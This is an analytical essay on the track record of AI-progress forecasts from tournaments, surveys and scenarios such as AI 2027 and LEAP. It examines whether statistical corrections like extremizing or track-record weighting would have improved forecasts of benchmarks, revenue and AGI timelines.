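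| Forecast | 64 yes-or-no questions | 88 numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple median | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Weighted and extremized | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Forecast from someone who knows nothing | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The corrections improved the score by 12% on yes-or-no questions and worsened it by 7% on numerical ones. A Metaculus researcher explained in the comments that the crowd had been overconfident on the numerical AI questions it got most wrong, and extremizing made that worse. The samples are small, and in Metaculus's simulations, even a perfectly calibrated crowd scored worse than 0.207 on those 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

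In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt began running contests in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks. For mid-2022 they expected about 13% on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, but the best model scored 50%. They also underestimated the score on a broad test of knowledge (57% forecast, 67.5% actual), and slightly overestimated the score on a test of how well image recognition withstands deliberate interference.

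AI researchers' survey forecasts were accurate at first but later underestimated the pace of progress. A 2016 survey asked 352 researchers about 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* rated their forecasts "just right" overall about six years later. In the next survey, in mid-2022, researchers expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do so within months of the survey.

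### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The institute reported how much probability each group had given to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
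| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

On the three benchmarks, the threshold is the score that AI actually reached. If each figure is the chance of doing at least that well, a well-calibrated group would average about 50% over many questions, not 100%. By that standard, the experts' average was about 25 points too low and the superforecasters' about 40. All four results also depended on the same wave of better language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones.

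Standard corrections would have made these forecasts worse. Relying on the superforecasters instead of the experts, a form of track-record weighting, would have cut the probability assigned to what happened by more than half. Extremizing the superforecasters' average away from a 50% baseline with a factor of 2 would have lowered that probability from 9.7% to 1.1%.

Shifting all the tournament's technology forecasts toward faster progress would have made the climate forecasts worse, because both groups were already far too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

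Across all 38 resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. Individuals did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend, and the median didn't clearly beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

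Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risks by 2100 that the organisers checked, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Weighting people by their short-run scores would therefore not reliably raise or lower a long-run risk estimate. Some disagreements will resolve before 2100. For example, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, while superforecasters gave 1%.

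### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The 421 respondents were far from typical. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

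Epoch AI published the results. The last column of this table shows the actual rise divided by the forecast rise, which is the factor that would have corrected the forecast. A value of 1 means the forecast needed no correction.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
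| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 2.3 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

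The benchmark forecasts were good on the whole, but revenue was almost twice its forecast and public concern was less than a third of its forecast. Even among the benchmarks, applying the same correction to every forecast would have helped very little. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was 6.6 points too low on average. Adding 6.6 points to each forecast would have reduced the typical miss only from 10.1 points to 9.8, even though that correction was calculated from the actual results.

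Part of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting figure rather than from respondents' judgement. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure would have given about $21.8 billion and closed 40% of the gap between forecast and actual revenue. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew 4.8 times in a year, while many respondents expected it to double or triple as before.

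The forecasters' calibration varied between questions as much as the direction of their errors did. About a third of the respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. These ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified and 58% of the time for revenue. Widening every range would have corrected the revenue forecasts but made the SWE-bench ranges, which were already too wide, even wider.

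Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three ratings. It dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so that forecast could not be scored. Extremizing the three medians from 50% with a factor of 2 would have worsened the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.29, because it would have pushed the 30% forecast down to 16%.

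The FrontierMath median was nearly perfect partly by luck, because it combined two groups that missed in opposite directions. When the survey opened, the best score was 2%. OpenAI then announced o3, a model that scored about 24%. The announcement reversed the bias within weeks. Epoch AI reports that the median among people who answered before it was about 30% below the final result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was about 10% too high. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 answered before and 275 after, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026).

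This survey also showed no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run views. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected them later. They scored slightly worse, but the difference could easily be chance.

### One forecaster in two rounds

AI Digest ran the survey again in January 2026, with questions that resolve at the end of the year. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the 2025 round, reviewed her old answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and then made new forecasts, so her record shows how one forecaster responded to learning about her errors.

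Her forecasts for 2025 had been too high on every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, and far too low on revenue, which she put at $17 billion. For the end of 2026 she predicted that METR's time horizon would reach 24 hours, meaning that AI would complete half of the software tasks that take a human expert that long. At the time the record was just under five hours. The time horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year in past years, which would have put it somewhat below 20 hours by December. She raised her forecast to 24 in case the recent, faster trend continued.

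METR's estimate for Anthropic's next model, released in February, was about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66. Within weeks, Planned Obsolescence (2026) called Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours much too conservative, and she now expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Her benchmark forecasts had been too high in one round and too low in the next, so subtracting her 2025 benchmark bias would have lowered the 24-hour forecast and increased its error. Weighting forecasters by track record would have had the same problem, since it would have given her a lot of influence just after she finished third.

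Her revenue forecast repeated the earlier pattern. She predicted $110 billion for December 2026, 3.6 times the total a year earlier. Her 2025 forecast had assumed growth of 3.8 times. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $100 billion by July, so her forecast will almost certainly be too low. Her 80th percentile was $300 billion, though, so the outcome will probably be inside her range.

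Cotra had also listed ten tasks, giving the five easier ones about an 80% chance each and the five harder ones about 20% each. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them in August, with more than four months of the year left. AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably produce a simple visual novel. Nobody had documented an AI organising a child's birthday party. Among the harder tasks, AI had completed only the one about publishable mathematics, and Cotra counted it as done "in spirit" because AI's explanations of its proofs were still poor.

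Overall she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics far ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She didn't mechanically raise her probabilities for more extreme events, such as AI taking over all AI research. She had chosen the ten tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which she thought also made them easier for AI.

### The pace of AI 2027

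*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of AI progress with dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its 2025 predictions by how fast each quantity was moving relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule.

In the scenario, the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. METR's time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the original graph, which contained an error.

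The authors put overall progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, depending on how they combined these results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%, with a median of 84%, though they trusted that method less. The choice of method therefore made as much difference as the later revision, which put the pace at about 75% in July 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then gave a range of 70% to 90%. By that point the authors had dropped some of the oldest predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had come in far behind schedule, which may explain some of the apparent acceleration.

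These grades allow a rough estimate of how much of the bias lasted. If both figures measure the average pace since publication, progress ran at 65% of the scenario's speed for the first nine months and must have run at about 90% over the next six to average 75% over all fifteen. The shortfall therefore shrank from 35% to 10%, leaving a little under a third of it. An analyst who kept stretching the scenario's dates to match the 65% pace would have expected a milestone the scenario placed six months away to take more than nine months, but at 90% speed it would take less than seven.

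Revenue grew faster than the scenario predicted. According to Todd, the largest AI company in the scenario was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the speed of AI coding at the start of the year also surprised the scenario's authors. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had hardly risen on the survey they used to measure it, although they suspected that the survey was missing a real change.

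### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP's benchmark forecasts have mostly been too low, sometimes by years. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to questions about AI in science, collected in August and September 2025 from respondents who included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Todd, a panellist who was more optimistic than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

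The table shows four other forecasts that AI overtook or nearly did.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro score in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn (superforecasters) | $100bn by July 2026 |
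| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The second row is the most surprising because the panel's forecast proved wrong so quickly. The record stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR published its new estimate, for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that more than seven months of 2026 remained.

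The biggest gaps were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey that Todd describes, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median forecast of around 2054 for AI solving a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. Murphy and colleagues report that LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

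Panellists may also have underestimated AI progress on ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with human forecasters. In early 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to outperform superforecasters on the benchmark by 2028, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute has since reported that several systems have probably matched superforecasters, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The forecast could still turn out right, because it was about AI outperforming superforecasters rather than matching them.

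Todd writes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

It is hard to say how much of the benchmark bias lasted from late 2025 to the spring of 2026, because the panel forecast different benchmarks in each period. One way to compare them is to divide the actual rise by the forecast rise, as in the AI Digest table. When panellists forecast LiveCodeBench Pro, the best models had each solved one problem in fifteen. In log-odds, the rise to 33% was 2.3 times the forecast rise. Todd gives a score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would make it 3.3 times. For the software tasks, the panel's forecast amounted to 1.2 doublings by December. In October, Todd thought his prediction of 5 to 9 hours was on track, which would be 1.5 to 2.2 times as many doublings as the panel forecast.

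An unbiased forecast has a ratio of 1, so the excess was between 1.3 and 2.3 in the first case and between 0.5 and 1.2 in the second. Between a fifth and nine tenths of the bias therefore remained. An analyst would have been right to carry some of it forward, but this range is too wide to determine whether k should be 0.2 or 0.9.

### Learning or different people

Forecasts of AI's score on FrontierMath show how much the choice of forecasters matters. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest's readers gave a median forecast of 40% by the end of that year. Some eight months later, with more evidence, most LEAP panellists predicted less than 32% by the end of 2026. The two medians came from different groups, and the readers were unusually confident about fast progress from the start, so the lower second median doesn't mean that forecasters became more pessimistic about AI while its scores were rising.

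The same caution applies to the improvement in benchmark forecasts, from far too low in the 2022 tournament to nearly right in the 2025 survey. It may reflect a change in who was forecasting rather than learning, because the tournament recruited domain experts and superforecasters, while the survey recruited readers of a newsletter about AI. LEAP's panel is more like the tournament's, and its benchmark forecasts were still too low in late 2025.

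Superforecasters have also gone from predicting slower AI progress than experts to predicting faster progress on at least one subject. In 2022 superforecasters gave much lower probabilities to AI progress than experts did, and in late 2025 experts still tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. By spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. If progress continues at its recent speed, an analyst who had learned from the 2022 results to favour experts would have moved this forecast in the wrong direction. The superforecasters may have learned more than the experts since 2022, or different superforecasters may have answered in 2026.

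The best evidence that forecasters learn from their errors comes from people who published their own scores, and it is mixed. Todd says he had corrected his earlier mistakes by the end of 2025. His later forecast for software tasks looks right, but his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Cotra reviewed her errors just as carefully, but her later forecast for software tasks proved too low within weeks. These cases may overstate how much forecasters learn, because people who learned nothing may be less likely to publish their scores.

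LEAP's organisers could settle much of this by checking, among people who forecast both FrontierMath in 2025 and the METR time horizon in 2026, whether those who missed by most in the first round adjusted most in the second. The change of benchmark would still make the result harder to interpret.

### Whether one correction would have worked

The table shows the direction of each group's errors by subject.

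| Forecasts | AI benchmarks | Money | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, from 2019 | Too low | Economic indicators slightly too high | Computing power and research papers too high |
| 2022 tournament | Too low | No scored AI question | Climate technology too high |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Mixed | Revenue far too low | Public concern too high |
| *AI 2027* | SWE-bench too high | Revenue too low, valuation too high | Public concern too high |
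| LEAP, 2025–26 | Too low | Revenue too low | No large effect on jobs or GDP expected, correctly |

Raising every forecast would have made LEAP's panel more accurate on benchmarks and revenue, but it would have worsened the climate forecasts in 2022 and the public concern forecasts in 2025. Correcting each subject separately is more likely to help, though for benchmarks the direction of the correction depends on who made the forecasts and when.

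Forecast errors have been more consistent in direction for public concern, which AI Digest readers and *AI 2027* both overestimated. The two sets of forecasters overlap in membership and outlook and used similar poll questions, so this is closer to one observation than two. Nardo describes the same weakness in Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions mostly held up while those about politics and culture mostly didn't.

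The case for a correction is strongest for revenue. The AI Digest forecast of 2025 revenue was too low by a factor of 1.4, after allowing for its outdated starting figure. Multiplying forecasts for the end of 2026 by 1.4 raises Cotra's from $110 billion to $154 billion and the superforecasters' from $90 billion to $126 billion. Cotra's corrected figure will be closer than her original if revenue ends the year above $132 billion, and the superforecasters' will be if it ends above $108 billion. Both seem likely, since revenue was $100 billion in July and growing fast. But the multiplier comes from a single year and would make forecasts too high once growth slowed to the rate forecasters expect.

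Some of the errors suggest changing the forecasting method instead of applying a fixed adjustment. On Cybench, Epoch AI thinks respondents erred partly because they reasoned about the test's difficulty instead of extending the existing trend. Todd's early forecasts were too slow for a similar reason. Cotra started from a trend but still forecast too low. Epoch AI's analyst made the opposite mistake on FrontierMath. In May 2025 he expected the score to clearly pass 50% by December, and he has since written that even 75% wasn't an unreasonable forecast. The actual score was 40.7%, but nine months later it was 94%. A bias measured at the end of a year can therefore depend heavily on whether a strong model came out just before or just after that date.

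## Surveys on AI timelines and risk, where no answer is known yet

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AI will match human workers, or of how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Analysts can only see how the answers change when a survey repeats a question. Those changes are still evidence about bias, because people who use information well shouldn't keep revising their forecasts in a predictable direction.

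### Researchers' answers since 2016

The longest series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks people who have published at leading AI conferences when they expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps involve judgement calls (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). The headline date is the year the combined curve reaches 50%.

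Another question asks when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all the questions stayed the same from one survey to the next.

| Survey | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Years away | All occupations automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2138 |
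| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

(AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the second date as 2059.)

The survey's headline question and its question about automating every occupation describe nearly the same event, yet in 2016 the answers were 77 years apart. Between 2016 and 2022, the headline date moved one year earlier, while the date for automating every occupation moved 26 years later. Whether researchers seemed to become more optimistic about the pace of AI therefore depends on which question you look at.

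Asterisk found that the median date for the surveys' 32 narrower milestones slipped by three years between 2016 and 2022, half as much as if the milestones had stayed the same number of years away. That constant distance is known as Platt's law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI are always about 30 years off. By contrast, researchers brought forward their date for AI proving theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, from 2066 to 2037.

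Most of these changes are between different people's answers. Only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, so the series can't show how much any individual learned.

AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle describes the researchers' expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Todd takes his median forecast of about 2054 for a Millennium-level mathematics problem from this survey. OpenAI's agents solved such a problem in the month AI Impacts published the results.

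The answers about risk have hardly changed. In both 2016 and 2022, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2019 survey of a different sample, found 2% on a similar question. In 2023 AI Impacts tried four wordings and reports a median of 5% or more on each. Researchers' forecasts for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier in about a year, without a clear change in their estimates of the danger.

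### The same panel nine months later

The question that LEAP repeated after nine months, about AI's impact on society by 2040, lets its organisers compare the same people's answers. It uses a scale that the statistician Nate Silver devised. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average forecasts among people who answered both times:

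| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters revised upward by about twice as much as experts and closed half the gap between the groups. They may have been slower to take in the same evidence or given weight to the experts' published answers. Individual forecasts were much noisier than these averages. About 15% of participants raised their forecasts by more than one level, while 11% lowered theirs by more than one.

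The superforecasters also gave earlier dates. Both groups think it 80% likely that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If so, the median superforecaster expects this by 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. Experts gave a 25% chance of its happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

The order was reversed in 2022. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) reports that superforecasters in that year's tournament expected an AI system that could pass a long Turing test and several other tests by 2060, while experts expected one by 2046. The definitions and many of the forecasters differed between the two rounds, so comparing them doesn't show whether anyone learned.

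### Forecasters who explain each revision

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, updates its forecasts every few months and lists its reasons. Its main milestone in the first half of 2026 was the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The table gives the authors' median dates.

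| Forecaster | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid 2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid 2030 | January 2030 |

The AI Futures Project had previously moved its dates later. In April it moved them earlier, in a post subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" This was partly because new data led it to think that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. But Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August changes were smaller, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says that it improved the modelling more than it changed the dates.

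In November the forecast dates moved much earlier. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed that AI alone was speeding it up by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", which could replace a company's whole human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

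### What revisions can show

A forecaster who gives AGI by 2040 a 30% chance today but expects to say 40% next month already has reason to believe 40%, and should say so now. A rational forecaster's current probability is therefore the average of the probabilities they might give later, and their past revisions don't help predict whether the next will be up or down. If a group's upward revisions tend to be followed by more upward revisions, its members are probably taking in news too slowly. If they tend to be followed by downward ones, its members are probably overreacting.

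This test works for the probability of an event by a fixed deadline, but it can mislead when applied to median dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any year if it hasn't already arrived. The median is then 20 years away, and it will still be 20 years away next year if AGI hasn't come. The date slips by a year every year, as under Platt's law, although the forecaster has made no mistake. If AGI doesn't arrive in the meantime, the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2040 falls from 38% in 2026 to 36% in 2027, which balances the small chance that AGI arrives and the probability jumps to 100%. So dates that keep slipping later are weak evidence of bias, though the passage of time can't explain dates that keep moving earlier.

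The economists Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko turned this idea into a regression that measures how slowly a group updates:

outcome − new forecast = c + β × (new forecast − old forecast) + error

The left side is the error that remains after a revision. If β is zero, the size of the revision doesn't help predict the remaining error. If β is positive, the group moved in the right direction but not far enough. In the simplest model, the average forecast closes a fraction G of the distance to the truth in each round, and β = (1 − G)/G. For professional forecasts of US inflation, the two economists found a β of about 1.2, which makes G about 0.45. If nothing else happens, each revision should then be in the same direction as the one before and 55% as large.

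The average forecast also moves too little when people hold different private evidence, so a positive β doesn't mean that any individual is irrational. Extremizing corrects this underreaction.

Nobody can estimate β for AGI dates yet, because the left side of the equation needs an outcome. An analyst could borrow the inflation figure instead. The 2023 survey brought the headline date forward by 13 years, to 2047, and applying the inflation figure would bring it forward another 16 years, to 2031. After the 2022 survey, the same rule would have moved the date by about one year. Most of the difference comes from ChatGPT's release between the two surveys, and inflation forecasts are little help in judging how far people should have moved in response.

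We can test whether one forecast revision predicts the next without knowing outcomes, but we need many revisions to do it. The three AI Impacts survey dates give only two revisions, which make one pair, too few to fit a line. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that 1,714 people answered the headline question in 2023. That many answers give a precise estimate of what researchers thought that autumn, but the respondents had all lived through the same year of AI news, so they provide only one observation of whether researchers as a group reacted too little to it.

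The Metaculus record is similarly short. Its median date for a general AI system moved from 2055 in January 2022 to 2040 that October, and then to 2033 by June 2025. If moves in either direction were equally likely, two in a row would go the same way half the time, three a quarter of the time, and six about 3% of the time. The AI Impacts, Metaculus and AI Futures revisions also overlap, because the forecasters are all responding to the same new models. Counting them as separate confirmations would exaggerate the evidence for slow updating.

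### When the question is about the panel

Before correcting a forecast, the analyst needs to know what the respondents were forecasting. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. The commentator titotal pointed out that the survey had instead asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. The institute has since changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose that scenario.

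A panellist's probability for an outcome can be far from their best forecast of the share of the panel that will choose it. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. Their best answer is 0.1 × 85 + 0.9 × 15, or 22%. Another panellist might give rapid progress a 26% chance but expect only 60% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, which makes their best answer 23%. These answers are averages because LEAP scores squared error. Under absolute error, the first panellist's best answer would be 15%, the share in the likelier case.

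Few people would work all this out during a long questionnaire, and at least one superforecaster has said he misread the question. Extremizing the 23% from a 50% baseline with a factor of 1.73 would give 11%, which would have no clear meaning because the 23% is an expected share of votes, not anyone's confidence in an event.

No official body will ever announce that AI progress was rapid, so the format lets the organisers score the forecasts by counting votes in 2030. titotal suggested also asking for the plain probability, so that readers learn what people believe and the organisers still have something to score.

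LEAP's AGI question has a milder version of the problem. It asks when more than half the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the experts' median of 2050 includes the time they expect the panel to take to agree. If they expect that to take three years, their date for AGI itself is around 2047, the same as the superforecasters' date for agreement.

Hadshar found a larger gap in the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and a 75% chance that he would by 2100. In a follow-up survey that asked about AGI directly, they gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The follow-up defined AGI more strictly and had more respondents, but a difference this large could hide any bias an analyst wanted to correct.

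### What each correction does to a date

Extremizing a timeline with a 50% baseline narrows the range of dates but leaves the median unchanged. Combining the LEAP experts' 80% with their conditional dates gives roughly a 20% chance of agreement on AGI by 2039. Extremizing with a factor of 1.73 lowers that to 8%. For an analyst who thinks the panel underestimates the speed of AI progress, this moves the near-term forecast in the wrong direction.

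Moving the median date requires a baseline. The same factor moves a median of 2050 to 2042 if the baseline is 2061, the answer researchers gave in 2016, but to 2057 if the baseline is 2040. Either baseline is hard to defend because nobody knows the panellists' shared prior, though LEAP could estimate it by adding Peker and Wilkening's extra question.

The factor is uncertain too. During the 2022 tournament, in which people discussed their forecasts in teams, the spread of superforecasters' predicted dates for advanced AI shrank by 38%. This suggests that they shared evidence and that their combined forecast needs a smaller factor.

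There is little track-record data for weighting these forecasts. Weighting the two groups' medians can only produce a date between 2047 and 2050. Weighting individual forecasters could change the estimate more, and one LEAP result could now inform those weights. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of LEAP's experts gave about an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. The 81% forecasts were much closer to the truth, but this is a single question about mathematics, and the people who did well on it may expect fast progress in everything.

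To subtract bias, an analyst must choose which past error to carry over. The mathematics forecast in the December 2024 survey was 28 years too late. Subtracting 28 years from the 2047 date for high-level machine intelligence gives 2019, four years before the survey that produced the 2047 date. Treating the error as a ratio doesn't help either. The mathematics forecast implied a wait of about 29 years and the real wait was 21 months, a factor of nearly 17. Dividing the 24 years that researchers expected in 2023 by 17 would have put human-level AI in early 2025.

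LEAP's forecast of software tasks is a more reasonable source. If Todd's prediction is correct, progress would be 1.5 to 2.2 times what the panel expected. Dividing the 24 years until 2050 by those factors gives dates between 2037 and 2042. But this assumes that an error on one software benchmark over eight months applies to all non-physical work for 24 years.

### Whether to move the dates earlier

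The main evidence for an earlier date is that scored forecasts were usually too low on AI benchmarks and revenue, and that most revisions since 2022 have been toward earlier dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many recent revisions look like people making up for earlier failures to update. He asks why anyone needed METR's report before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own pace. If he is right, people who haven't yet changed their minds probably will, and an analyst can anticipate their revisions.

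The main reply is that many forecasters have already caught up. The AI Futures Project moved its dates in November because of METR's estimate, so an analyst who moves them again for the same reason is counting it twice. Mowshowitz himself worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline when it is only a possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50%, though not far below. Forecasters in general may also update too slowly while the small group who read every new report overreact, so a correction that suits a broad survey of researchers might be wrong for specialists.

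LEAP's experts gave their 2050 date in the spring, months before METR's report and the Millennium Prize result, so they couldn't have taken either into account. An analyst using that date in December has good reason to move it earlier because the forecast is old, and this would be true even if the panel had never been biased. The adjustment should disappear once the panel answers again.

One argument for leaving the forecast AGI dates uncorrected is that nobody has measured a bias in them. If anything, old forecasts suggest a bias toward early dates, because forecasters habitually placed AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and the earliest of those dates have passed. But until AGI arrives, forecasts can only be proved too early, as a forecast of AGI by 2000 has been. Every forecast resolved before then will therefore be too early, whatever the group's real bias. The evidence for the habit also comes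 from a small set of old predictions.

Another argument is that short-run benchmarks are a poor guide to the long run. LEAP's definition of AGI covers at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every occupation, and AI could saturate one benchmark after another and still fail at some of those tasks for years. AI has not yet had large effects on employment, which fits this view. However, progress on such tasks may depend on AI speeding up AI research, and evidence about that since the spring has mostly favoured earlier dates.

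On balance, a modest shift of the spring dates looks justified, but none of the methods above gives a defensible size for it. The answers to the two AI Impacts questions differed by 69 years in 2023, far more than any plausible correction. This suggests that many respondents don't have a settled date in mind that an analyst could adjust.

### Why a correction for speed does not fit the risk

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP's panellists estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. The table applies several corrections to the experts' 62%.

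| Correction | Result |
|---|---|
| Extremize by 1.73 from 50% | 70% |
| Extremize by 1.73 from 35%, the public's median | 79% |
| Extremize by 1.73 from 80% | 46% |
| Put all the weight on superforecasters | 70% |
| Apply the Bright Line Watch correction for pessimism | 27% |

All of these baselines are debatable. The public's answer might represent what someone with no special evidence would say. An analyst might instead choose 80%, because most powerful technologies have caused at least one accident that killed 50 people. The last row uses the curve Little fitted to forecasts by Bright Line Watch's political scientists. It cuts a forecast of 62% by more than half. Those forecasts are one of the few scored records of experts predicting harm, but the harms were very different.

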